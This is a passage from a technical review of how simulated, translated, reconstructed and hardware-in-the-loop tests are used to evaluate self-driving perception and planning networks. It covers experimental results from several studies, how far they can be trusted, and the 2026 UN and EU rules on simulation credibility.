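| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.522 | 2.1 | 1.94 s |
| SAEVAE | 0.05 s | 0.364 | 1.4 | 2.11 s |
| CycleGAN | 0.30 s | 0.469 | 1.7 | 2.72 s |
| Style transfer | 4.69 s | 0.522 | 2.1 | 19.37 s |

The networks had an error of 0.245 on images in the style they were trained on. SAEVAE therefore closed 57% of the gap in error between the two styles, CycleGAN 19%, and style transfer none of it. SAEVAE added only about 8% to the computing time. Amini and Nejati call both SAEVAE's and CycleGAN's overheads negligible, but CycleGAN's was 40%, which would lengthen a ten-hour test campaign to 14 hours.

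According to the paper's summary of its results, translators reduced the frequency and severity of failures by up to 80%. That figure seems to be the increase in one network's average distance to the edge of the lane, from 1.18 to 2.13. The number of lane departures fell by at most 40%.

These results don't show that the tests became more accurate. The steering experiments used images from the Udacity Jungle dataset instead of real photographs, and Amini and Nejati acknowledge that the dataset is not from the real world. More importantly, nobody knows how often the networks would leave the lane on those 100 roads in an accurate test. If a network can't handle a sharp bend, a translator that keeps it on the road there hides a failure. Testing the networks on the same roads in the environment that supplied the training images would have provided a failure rate for comparison.

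The team also tested a car-detection network on real photographs from KITTI and their simulated counterparts. Its average precision on the photographs was only 0.0143 out of 1. Either the detector hardly worked or the published figures have an error, so its results are weak evidence about translation.

The team also examined whether translation makes a test set less able to expose faults. They estimated the number of distinct faults by counting clusters in each network's internal activity. For the steering network Autumn, SAEVAE raised the count from 2 to 83 even though the number of lane departures on the 100 roads fell, so some of the clusters may reflect variation that the translator introduced.

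Translation also changed how well offline errors predicted lane departures. With SAEVAE, the correlation rose by 0.87 for Autumn, 1.32 for Chauffeur and 0.29 for Epoch, and fell by 0.10 for DAVE-2. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, Chauffeur's must have been −0.32 or lower without translation, which means that roads with larger offline errors tended to have fewer departures. This suggests that offline tests on raw simulator images can be misleading. With CycleGAN, the correlation changed much less for Autumn and Epoch, and it fell for Chauffeur.

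### Choosing a translator without a real car

A team with several translators needs a way to pick one, and using an image measure would take the least work. Lambertenghi and Stocco examined whether 13 such measures predict how a network behaves on translated images. They trained pix2pix for about 23 hours and CycleGAN for about 2.5 hours for each task, and saved three versions of each, roughly 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through training.

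To test vehicle detection, the researchers used 1,064 pairs of KITTI photographs and simulated copies. To test steering on the Donkey Car, they matched 197 simulated and real images by hand. They ran the networks on the simulated, translated and real images and compared the errors. All the tests were offline.

The best translator depended on the task. For steering, errors on images from two CycleGAN versions and one pix2pix version did not differ significantly from errors on real images. For vehicle detection, this was true only of the most fully trained CycleGAN. Ten times as much training didn't improve pix2pix, although its use of label maps should help it keep vehicles in place.

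The next table shows how some of the measures correlated with the network's error, relative to its error on real images. Each range covers the three versions of a translator. SSIM and PSNR are higher for more similar images, so their correlations should be strongly negative if they are useful measures. For the measure in the last row, the correlations should be strongly positive.

| Measure | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Steering, CycleGAN | Steering, pix2pix |
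| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Segmentation error for one class | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

SSIM and PSNR were somewhat useful for steering with CycleGAN, but misleading for vehicles with pix2pix, where the images that matched the photographs more closely led to larger errors.

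Lambertenghi and Stocco devised the last measure themselves. They fine-tuned a segmentation network for each task, ran it on the translated image and compared the result with the label map, counting only vehicles for one task and only the road for the other. In effect, the measure checks whether the translated image still shows the object that matters for the task. It was the only measure whose correlation with the error had the expected sign for both tasks and all six translators. When they counted all the classes, the correlations were much weaker, between −0.09 and 0.26.

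Even so, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the network's error. For vehicle detection with the best CycleGAN, the one a team would most want to use, the correlation was 0.15. The measure may be more useful for detecting a badly trained translator than for choosing between good ones.

Measures for whole sets of images correlated somewhat better with the errors. FID had a correlation of 0.64 with the steering error but only 0.24 with the detection error, while the kernel inception distance had a correlation of 0.54 with both. If each value was computed from the six translated sets, as the study's design suggests, none of these correlations is statistically significant, because they would have to exceed 0.81.

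### Diffusion models in testing

The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several diffusion models that generate the driving scenario itself instead of redrawing images. RADE produces the paths of several vehicles at a risk level the tester chooses, and DiffRoad generates roads in a standard file format. If a conventional simulator then renders the scene, the labels are still exact, but the gap in appearance between simulated and real images remains.

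Researchers have also begun to use diffusion models on simulated images. *Cam2Sim* cites a 2025 study by Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella on using these models to extend driving tests to new domains. A tester could describe a snowy evening in words instead of collecting thousands of photographs to train a GAN.

Computing time is likely to be a greater obstacle here than with GANs. Suppose each pass took 0.3 s, the time CycleGAN needs for a whole image in Amini and Nejati's tests, and the model needed 20 passes. Each image would then take 6 s, and one minute of driving at 20 frames per second would take two hours. This may be acceptable for 1,200 separate images but hardly for a search with thousands of closed-loop runs. The model also must keep details the same from one frame to the next, or a parked car might change shape as the test vehicle approaches.

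Attaoui and Pastore expect diffusion models to replace some costly simulators, but they consider it infeasible for a diffusion model to generate a landscape together with its label map. Their substitute scores could still guide a search through the unlabelled images. A person would then have to decide whether each apparent failure was real, without a simulated scene for comparison.

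## Replacing parts of the simulation with recordings or real equipment

Testers can replace part of the simulation with something real, such as a recorded drive, a physical camera or a whole car. Each replacement removes some simulation errors, but it usually limits what testers can change, and connecting the real and simulated parts can introduce new errors.

### Replaying a recording

Log replay feeds recorded sensor data to a driving system as if the data were arriving live. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts from nine companies in six countries. Some of the experts described replaying real driving logs or reconstructing and extending them. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies, 63 of which use recorded test cases.

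Replayed images contain real light, lens errors and sensor noise, so they have no appearance gap as long as the car still uses the same camera. But the recording cannot respond to the system under test, so when the system brakes, it receives the images it would get if the brakes had failed. Suppose the recorded driver kept going at 20 m/s, while the system brakes at 8 m/s². After one second, the car should be 4 m behind its recorded position. If the recording then shows a pedestrian 10 m away and 173 pixels high, the correct image would show her 14 m away and 123 pixels high.

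Replay remains accurate until the system first acts differently from the recorded driver. For emergency braking, that is long enough to measure the distance at which the network first detects a pedestrian. A plant model can then use that distance to predict whether the car stops in time. This method doesn't work for a steering network, because it acts on every frame.

Some benchmarks add a little feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that in the first version of NAVSIM, the driving system plans once from recorded images, and the benchmark then follows that plan for a few seconds. The second version adds a second stage that uses synthetic images, which depend on what the system did in the first stage. A full closed loop needs a new image at every step, from the car's current position.

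### Fitting a scene to recordings

A program needs a 3D model of the scene to render a view that the camera never recorded. Artists build this model for a conventional simulator. In neural reconstruction, a program builds it from recorded images, adjusting the model until its renderings match them.

#### Neural radiance fields

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that takes a position in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density. Empty air should have a density near zero and a wall a high one. To render a pixel, the program divides the line of sight into short stretches and asks the network for the colour cᵢ and density σᵢ of each. A stretch of length δᵢ has the opacity

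aᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)

and the colour of the pixel is the sum over all stretches of

(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁) aᵢcᵢ

The factors in brackets give the share of light that passes through everything in front. If a line of sight crosses three stretches with opacities of 0.1, 0.8 and 1 and brightnesses of 200, 50 and 120, their weights are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.18, and the pixel's brightness is about 78.

During fitting, the program compares these pixels with those of the photographs and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This requires the camera's position for each photograph. The fitted network represents one scene, typically a drive of about 20 seconds, and can render it from other positions.

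Photographs determine a building's shape only if they are taken from several positions, because a wrong shape would not match them all. If the camera sees a wall only from nearly the same direction, many shapes fit the photographs equally well.

#### 3D Gaussian splatting

3D Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a long list of soft-edged ellipsoids, called Gaussians. Each has a centre, a covariance matrix that gives its size and orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The program adjusts these numbers until the renderings match the photographs. To draw an image, it projects the Gaussians onto the image plane, sorts them by distance and blends their colours with the same kind of sum as a NeRF.

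This is usually much faster, because the program doesn't have to run a network for many points along every line of sight. *Real2Sim* (2026) reports about 28 frames per second on two recorded street scenes. Its sample images closely match the photographs, but they come from the same stretch of video the program used for fitting, so they don't show how good a new view would be.

#### Moving and adding vehicles

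A tester who wants to move a car needs it separate from the street. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, therefore fit the background and the vehicles separately. They mask moving objects out of the street recordings, and take their vehicles from a collection of cars photographed from all sides. Each vehicle has its own coordinate system. To place it in the street with rotation R and position t, the program changes the centre μ and covariance Σ of each of its Gaussians:

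μ_street = Rμ + t

Σ_street = RΣRᵀ

The program also rotates the pattern of colours, so that each side of the car keeps its own appearance. If the photographs show the sun reflected brightly on the left door, that reflection therefore turns with the car, although the real sun would stay where it is. Li and colleagues estimate the local light from the colours of the surrounding background, adjust the car's colours to match, and darken the ground beneath it to imitate a shadow.

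Another problem is that a fitted scene's coordinates may not line up exactly with those of the map that the traffic simulation uses. When Li and colleagues switched off the step that aligns the two, the average error in the vehicles' paths rose from 0.05 m to 0.48 m, about half the safety margin in the braking example.

Reconstruction also provides fewer automatic labels than a conventional simulator. The program has the exact position of every car it inserted, but a parked van in the background has no label unless a person or another network adds one.

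### Where reconstructions break down

Errors in the image grow as the simulated camera moves away from the recorded path. Suppose a wall is 20 m away but the fitted model puts it at 22 m. From the recorded position, the wall can look perfect. If the camera moves 2 m to the side, the wall should shift by 96 pixels in the image but shifts by only 87. Because other surfaces have different errors, the image starts to warp or blur. Such views are likely in a closed-loop test because a failing system leaves the path that the human driver took.

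Weather and light are difficult because fitting assumes that all photographs show the same scene. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) notes that NeRFs have trouble when the weather or lighting changes between images or when something passes in front of the camera. Moving droplets and lens flare have no fixed position in the street. In 2026, Li and colleagues still list reflections, cast shadows and light that bounces several times among the weaknesses of their method.

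Many of these programs treat each road user as a rigid body, which works for a car but not for a pedestrian whose legs move. This is a serious gap for safety testing. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) excludes pedestrians from its crash tests for this reason, and DecoupleGS also handles mainly rigid objects. Such a simulator could show the car from the braking example a stationary van, but not a convincing person walking into the road.

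To simulate an event that nobody recorded, the tester must combine parts of existing recordings. A car from one recording can block the lane in another, but the recordings have no data for the back of a vehicle filmed only from the front, or for the road surface beneath a parked car that drives away in the simulation. Ljungbergh and colleagues reduce the first problem by mirroring cars, since the left and right sides usually look alike.

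### Detection on real and reconstructed images

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) measured how such errors affect networks trained on photographs. The researchers used nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives, and a driving NeRF called NeuRAD. For each drive, they held back some of the photographs, fitted the NeRF to the rest, and rendered the missing views. These views lie between recorded ones, which makes them easier to render than most views in a closed-loop test. They also left out night drives and heavy rain.

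They tested three networks that detect road users and one, MapTRv2, that maps lane lines, kerbs and crossings. The table shows mean average precision, the usual detector score averaged over classes. To measure detection agreement, the team scored the detections on rendered images using those on the photographs as the correct answers, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. A value of 100 means the two sets of detections match.

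| Network | Photographs | Rendered images | Relative loss | Detection agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

PETR and BEVFormer have practically the same precision on photographs, but BEVFormer's is much higher on the rendered images. A team that used this reconstruction to choose between them would see a large difference that doesn't exist on real images. The loss of precision on rendered images would also produce many false alarms.

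#### Adapting the network to the simulator

Lindström and colleagues then tried to make the networks less sensitive to rendering errors. Further training with rendered images mixed in raised FCOS3D's score on rendered images from 13.5 to 23.5 but lowered its score on photographs from 32.2 to 31.2. They also trained an image translator to add NeRF-like flaws to ordinary photographs, which avoids having to fit a NeRF to each scene. Training on these images raised FCOS3D's score on rendered images to 24.5 without lowering its score on photographs, but PETR's score on photographs fell from 38.6 to 31.4.

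This approach changes the network under test to suit the simulator, which is acceptable if the team then puts the adapted network in the car. If the team keeps the original, the simulated results are for a different network from the one in the car. Adaptation made PETR worse on photographs, so a team that uses the adapted network has to check that it hasn't become worse on real roads.

#### Leaving the recorded path

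The team also moved the simulated cameras sideways, using the networks trained on translated images. Here FID compares the rendered images with real ones, and a lower value means a closer match:

| Sideways shift | FID | Agreement, FCOS3D | Agreement, PETR | Agreement, BEVFormer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0 | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 m | 77.0 | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| 2 m | 95.7 | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

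A full lane change would move the car about 3.5 m, well beyond the range of this test. However, the table overstates the rendering error, because even a real camera 2 m to the side would see some objects better and others worse. With the cameras turned by 90°, the network MapTRv2 scored only 5.2 in one test, but training on rendered views from many angles raised its score to 17.3. Part of the original drop in score therefore came from the network's lack of experience with such views. The training also raised its score on photographs slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5.

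For BEVFormer, FID and LPIPS tracked detection agreement better than pixel-based measures did. Lindström and colleagues suggest using FID to decide how far a simulated car may stray before the images become unreliable, because it doesn't need a matching photograph. This is useful, but a limit set with one detector might be wrong for another. FCOS3D's detection agreement fell by about a third in the first metre and little more in the second, while BEVFormer's fell steadily.

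### Crash tests in reconstructed streets

Ljungbergh and colleagues used NeuRAD for closed-loop tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. At each step, NeuRAD renders the views from the car's cameras, and the driving system plans a path for the next three seconds. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. The cycle repeats from the new position.

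The tests place another vehicle on a collision course in 14 recorded street scenes. It either stands in the lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the tested car simply continues, they collide after about four seconds. The team ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. A run without a collision scores 5, and any other run scores

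4 × max(0, 1 − impact speed / impact speed without any reaction)

A car that slows from 20 to 12 m/s before hitting a stationary vehicle therefore scores 1.6.

The team tested UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path directly from camera images. UniAD normally includes a correction step that pushes the path away from detected obstacles. The team tested both networks with and without this step, and added a simple comparison program that drives straight on and brakes if the network's own detector reports an object less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

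| System | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple braking on UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple braking on VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

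The result for stationary vehicles is fairly convincing because the comparison program, which received the same rendered images through the same detectors, avoided more than 90% of the collisions. The vehicle was therefore clearly recognisable. UniAD and VAD mostly hit it because of how they planned, and Ljungbergh and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

The evidence is weaker for the other two kinds of test, because simple braking failed every time and so can't serve as a check. UniAD detected the oncoming vehicle in 97% of cases at 15 to 25 m, which again suggests a planning fault. But VAD detected only 64% of vehicles approaching from the side at that distance, partly because its detection range to the side is 15 m.

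Ljungbergh and colleagues also compared the planners on original and rendered versions of the ordinary drives. UniAD's average error three seconds ahead rose from 1.16 to 1.24 m, and VAD's from 1.01 to 1.16 m. The increases are small, but nothing dangerous happens in those drives, so the comparison can't show whether a planner would react to a real emergency as it did to a rendered one. The simulated vehicle also responds without delay and has unlimited grip. With realistic brakes, some of the near misses would probably have been collisions.

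*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports that its own driving network scored higher in the head-on tests, averaging 2.38 compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. A run without a collision scores 5, so the network avoided a collision in at most 48% of its runs.

### Newer reconstructed simulators

More recent simulators mostly use Gaussian splatting. Li and colleagues tested UniAD on real images and on renderings of the same scenes from four simulators, including their own. Their recordings included dusk and night, which Lindström and colleagues had left out or mostly avoided. These are the developers' own measurements:

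| Images given to UniAD | Average error of the planned path | Shortest time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

An average error that differs by only 6 cm is encouraging, although similar averages can hide different plans for individual images.

In closed-loop tests, driving scores were higher in DecoupleGS (0.884) than in RealEngine (0.682) or OASim (0.748). Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, but they had no real drives for comparison, and a simulator can also raise the score by making the task too easy.

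Simulators also differ in whether other traffic reacts to the tested car. In DecoupleGS, the surrounding cars react because they follow rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. In the tests that *Lao Siji* (2026) ran in the reconstructed simulator AlpaSim, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements. If the tested car stops where the recorded driver kept going, a car behind may drive into it, and that collision is weak evidence about the tested system.

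*Lao Siji* adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with practice drives in AlpaSim. A private set of test scenes keeps developers from tuning their systems to the test, but a system could still learn to exploit flaws in AlpaSim's renderer, which appear in both the practice drives and the test. Tests in HUGSIM and Odyssey, two other simulators that use reconstructed scenes, partly check for this. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes HUGSIM's score as the completed share of the route multiplied by a score for safety and comfort. These benchmarks rank driving systems within reconstructed scenes, which doesn't establish how often any of the systems would fail on a road.

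Parking may suit reconstruction better than road traffic because the car moves slowly through a small area that a team can record from many positions. *REAP* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting to train a parking system for transfer to the real world.

### World models that generate the next view

A learned world model generates the camera images that should follow from recent images and the car's next action. It is trained on large collections of driving video. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a loop that begins with a recording from before the event of interest. The driving system chooses an action, the simulator updates the car's position, and the world model generates new views for all the cameras, to which the driving system then responds.

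A model that has learned from enough video might show people walking, spray from a lorry or a car that the original camera never recorded. Nobody would have to reconstruct each street or build a model of each pedestrian. However, if the model predicts images without storing a 3D scene, nothing keeps a parked van the same size when the camera turns away and back. Li and colleagues cite such inconsistencies and slow image generation as reasons to prefer Gaussian splatting, though they are promoting a rival method.

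For safety tests, the rarity of accidents in the training video may be a bigger problem. A model trained on thousands of hours of video in which the car ahead always moved off in time may generate the same outcome when the tested system fails to brake, and the test would give false confidence. The test oracle may also have to rely on another network's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian, which a conventional simulator provides exactly.

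As evidence of practical value, *X-World 1.6* reports that its developers' training process has run from start to finish and that their internal road testers noticed better driving afterwards. The paper gives no measured comparison for this, and the evidence concerns only training. A simulator can be useful for training and still predict test results poorly.

An independent test of a world model could use pairs of drives on a closed track, one in which the car brakes for a dummy and one in which it steers around the dummy. The tester gives the model the opening seconds of the braking drive and the actions from the steering drive, then compares the generated video with the camera recording of the steering drive. Replaying only the braking drive's own actions would be an easier test, because it wouldn't check whether the model can predict what happens when the car acts differently.

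### Keeping real equipment in the test

Recordings make the images more realistic, but they leave the camera, computer and car untested. Song and colleagues report that practitioners use hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop tests to find hardware failures and delays, which software simulation cannot expose. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 28 studies with a real vehicle in the loop on a road or track, 21 that mix real and virtual surroundings, and only three with a camera in the loop. They count six that use NeRFs or Gaussian splatting.

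| Set-up | What is real | What remains simulated | Errors the connection can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera facing a screen | Lens, sensor, image processing, computer | Scene, traffic, motion of the car | Low brightness and contrast, visible screen pixels, wrong focus, display delay |
| Synthetic signal in place of the camera | Computer and driving software | Scene, lens, sensor, motion of the car | Wrong signal format or timing |
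| Virtual road users in live images | Car, road, daylight, camera | The added road users | Wrong position, light or overlap with real objects, drawing delay |
| Real car in simulated traffic | Steering, brakes, positioning, control computer | Traffic and perception inputs | Positioning errors, delay between the real and virtual car |

#### A camera in front of a screen

In a camera-in-the-loop test, a real camera films a screen that shows the simulated scene. The test includes the camera's real lens, sensor noise and processing, which are all hard to simulate.

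But a screen reproduces a street poorly. An ordinary monitor may be a hundred times dimmer than a sunlit road. At the same exposure, each camera pixel collects a hundredth of the photons, so its noise is ten times larger relative to the signal. Lengthening the exposure to compensate may blur movement or capture the screen's flicker. The screen also can't reproduce the contrast between low sun and deep shade. Everything on it is at the same distance, and a camera focused for the road may need an extra lens to focus on it.

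The display can also add a delay that the real car would not have. In the braking example, an extra 80 ms turns a stop 1 m short of the pedestrian into a collision at about 3 m/s. Testers can measure this delay by showing a flash on the screen and timing how long it takes to reach the computer.

Feeding images directly into the computer removes the need for a screen, but the lens and sensor are then simulated rather than real, and the signal has to match the camera's exactly. For example, if the computer expects one colour per pixel, which is what most sensors supply, an image with all three colours in each pixel will not work.

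Three studies in the survey replace simulated weather with chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray in front of real sensors or vehicles. The droplets are real, so they bend and scatter light correctly without anyone having to model them.

#### Virtual road users in a real car's images

Sim-on-Wheels keeps the car, its sensors and its controls real, and adds virtual road users. For example, software can draw a pedestrian into the camera images while the car drives across an empty site. The driving system then brakes the car, and the real suspension and tyres respond, without putting anyone in danger.

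The software has to put the pedestrian in the right place in every frame, even when the car brakes and its nose dips. Suppose the nose dips by 1° and the software doesn't correct for it. With the camera from the earlier example, the road ahead moves up the image by about 17 pixels, while the pedestrian stays where she was. If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground and she is 26 m away, her feet will be 72 pixels below the horizon instead of 55. A network that estimates distance from where her feet meet the road would place her only 20 m away and might brake harder than it should.

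A computer-generated person added to real camera images must disappear when she passes behind a real lamp post, and her shadow must fall in the right direction. If the car has radar or lidar, the software must add her to their data too, or they will show nothing where the camera shows a person. The appearance gap also remains for the object that matters most, because she is still computer-generated even though the rest of the image is real.

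#### A real car in simulated traffic

AD-VILS combines a car's real steering, brakes, positioning and control hardware with simulated traffic and simulated perception inputs. The car can move over real ground while its driving software reacts to simulated vehicles, unlike the stationary car on the test bench described earlier.

To check the platform's reliability, its developers compared matched simulated and real runs by speed, path, steering and yaw (the direction in which the car points), according to the survey's classification. Agreement on these measures supports using the platform to study how the car moves. The survey lists no collision or pass-rate comparison for it, so the check doesn't establish how often simulated and real tests would give the same verdict. It also can't validate the recognition of real pedestrians, because the perception inputs are simulated.

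Position errors can matter when a test's safety margin is small. If the positioning system puts the car 0.5 m behind its true location, every virtual obstacle ahead appears 0.5 m further away than it should, and the car may pass a test only because of the error.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Realism of the images | Events never recorded | Feedback | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
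| Log replay | Real | None | None | Low once the recordings exist |
| Reconstruction | Good near the recorded path, but network-dependent | Mainly rigid vehicles in recorded streets | Yes, less reliable far from the path | Recording and fitting each scene |
| World model | Can be high, but consistency is uncertain | Potentially many, hard to verify | Yes, if the model responds correctly | Large training set, much computing per frame |
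| Camera facing a screen | Real camera, artificial scene | Anything the simulator can draw | Yes | Laboratory rig, runs in real time |
| Virtual road users in live images | Real except for what the software adds | Many, on the available site | Yes, with real vehicle motion | Car, crew and empty site |
| Real car in simulated traffic | Simulated | Anything the simulator can draw | Yes, with real vehicle motion | Car, crew and empty site |

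The last two approaches also require a lot of preparation. One practitioner told Song and colleagues that it can take considerable engineering effort to fit a vehicle with cameras and positioning equipment and to get access to its internal signals. A real car can also drive only one scenario at a time, whereas a team can run a thousand reconstructed scenes in parallel.

A sensible way to test the emergency brake from the earlier example would be to use recordings of real pedestrians to measure when the network detects them, and a real car with virtual obstacles to measure how far it travels before it stops. Adding the two results assumes that braking doesn't affect detection. That is true for the first detection, but braking then makes the car's nose dip and the image shake, so the network may stop detecting the pedestrian and release the brakes. A few runs on a track with a moving dummy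 would test detection and braking together.

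## Using simulation results as safety evidence

To sell a car with the emergency brake from the earlier examples, a manufacturer has to convince an authority that the car is safe. Its evidence can include simulated stops, recordings and track tests, but it has to explain why the simulated stops count as evidence about a real car.

### What a safety case contains

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft United Nations rules, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. In the braking example, the claim might be that the real car stops short of a stationary pedestrian from any speed up to 20 m/s, on a dry road in daylight. The evidence might be 10,000 simulated runs in which the car always stopped in time.

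A safety argument has to connect simulation results to the claim about the real vehicle. For example, if a car's pedestrian detection and braking are tested in 10,000 simulated runs, the argument has to show that the simulated brakes match measured ones, that the network doesn't detect simulated pedestrians from further away than real ones, and that the runs cover the clothes, positions and light that occur on real roads. Each of these statements needs its own evidence. If the simulated pedestrians are too easy to see, another 100,000 runs will not make the claim any more credible.

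One expert described to Song and colleagues how goal structuring notation can organise a safety case. This type of diagram splits the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The expert found it difficult to decide how safe is "safe enough", and the notation doesn't resolve that question.

### Why a simulator can suit one claim and not another

If the claim is only that the car's planner brakes in time when it knows where a pedestrian is, the simulator can give the planner her exact position. It can show her as a grey box or not draw her at all, as long as the simulated brakes and tyres behave like the real ones. The same simulator can't show that a network detects pedestrians from 30 m at dusk, because a network trained on photographs of people has nothing to recognise in a grey box.

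Planning tests still need realistic perception errors. Suppose the real network fails to detect the pedestrian for three frames as the car reaches the 26 m mark. At 20 frames per second, the car brakes 0.15 s late, travels another 3 m and hits her at about 5.7 m/s. The same planner would pass this test if it always received perfect positions. Engineers can measure such detection gaps in recordings of real pedestrians and insert them into the simulated positions. This makes the planning test more realistic without requiring realistic images.

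The practitioners in the July 2026 study by Song and colleagues made the same distinction. They considered a simulator adequate or inadequate only for a stated purpose, and said that one suitable for planning or control might be unfit for testing perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. Two of them said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce. One of these two added that a network can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on the vehicle's computer. A simulated result for the original network may therefore not apply to the one in the car, even if the simulated images are perfect.

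The study interviewed only nine people, one from each of nine companies, for 45 to 75 minutes each. The researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts, four had only two to four years of experience with automated driving, and none was based in the United States. The researchers also did not observe any testing. The interviews therefore explain why testers hold this view but can't show how common it is. Measurements do support the view. For example, three detectors lost 24% to 58% of their precision on reconstructed street scenes.

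### Which rules were in force in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems: Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) and UN Regulation No. 185. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two contain identical rules, and the forum voted twice because they belong to two international agreements with different members.

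Under the global regulation, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026). Its other requirements include a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An amendment proposed in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs).

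Adoption did not bring either text into force everywhere. Countries can write the global regulation into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The official United Nations (2026) notice for Regulation No. 185, dated 30 July 2026, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected. This contradicts UN News, which had expected it to enter into force in about a month.

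The European Union already had its own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Under a small-series scheme, manufacturers can register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. As a first step towards lifting that limit, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

| Text | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
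| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks | In force, last amended in March |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Adopted in June, for countries to write into their own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Draft, not in force before the end of January 2027 |

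Rules for simulation also cover cars in which the driver stays responsible. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of simulated tests.

### A credibility assessment, step by step

A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether a simulation is accurate enough for a stated use. The European Commission sets out the procedure in Annex III of its 2022 regulation. The manufacturer documents each step in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews it and may run its own physical tests. The steps below apply the procedure to the emergency brake, with invented numbers.

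#### Intended use

The manufacturer first describes the test objective, the simulation tools and the assumptions behind them. Here the objective is to predict whether, once the network has detected a stationary pedestrian, the car stops before reaching her from speeds of up to 20 m/s on a dry, level road. This objective excludes perception, for which the manufacturer needs other evidence.

How thoroughly a simulation tool must be assessed depends on how badly people could be hurt and how much its results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need one only if the assessor asks, and others need none. A brake model used to help decide whether a car goes on sale needs a full assessment.

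#### Required accuracy

The manufacturer then decides how far simulation and reality may differ, and justifies why this tolerance is suitable for the test objective. If the car is supposed to stop 1 m short of the pedestrian, an error of 0.5 m might be acceptable, but an error of 2 m would not.

The procedure sets no numerical limits. This is reasonable, because the same limit could hardly suit both parking and motorway driving, but it lets a manufacturer choose a lenient limit. In Ul Haq and colleagues' steering experiments, for example, a tolerance of 2.5° was almost three times one network's usual error. An authority would have to notice such a mismatch and object.

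#### Verification of the software

Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. The Commission's procedure divides verification into finding errors in the code, estimating numerical errors, and measuring how sensitive the results are to each input.

With a constant deceleration of 8 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs exactly 25 m to stop. Suppose the simulator advances in steps of 0.1 s. In each step, it moves the car forward at its current speed and then lowers the speed by 0.8 m/s. This gives a stopping distance of 26 m. If it lowers the speed before moving the car, the result is 24 m, which could hide a collision. With steps of 0.01 s, the two versions give 25.1 m and 24.9 m, so the numerical error is small compared with the margin of 1 m.

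In the sensitivity analysis, raising the speed by 1% adds about 0.5 m to the stopping distance, while lowering the deceleration by 1% adds about 0.25 m, so speed needs more careful measurement than deceleration.

#### Validation against measurements

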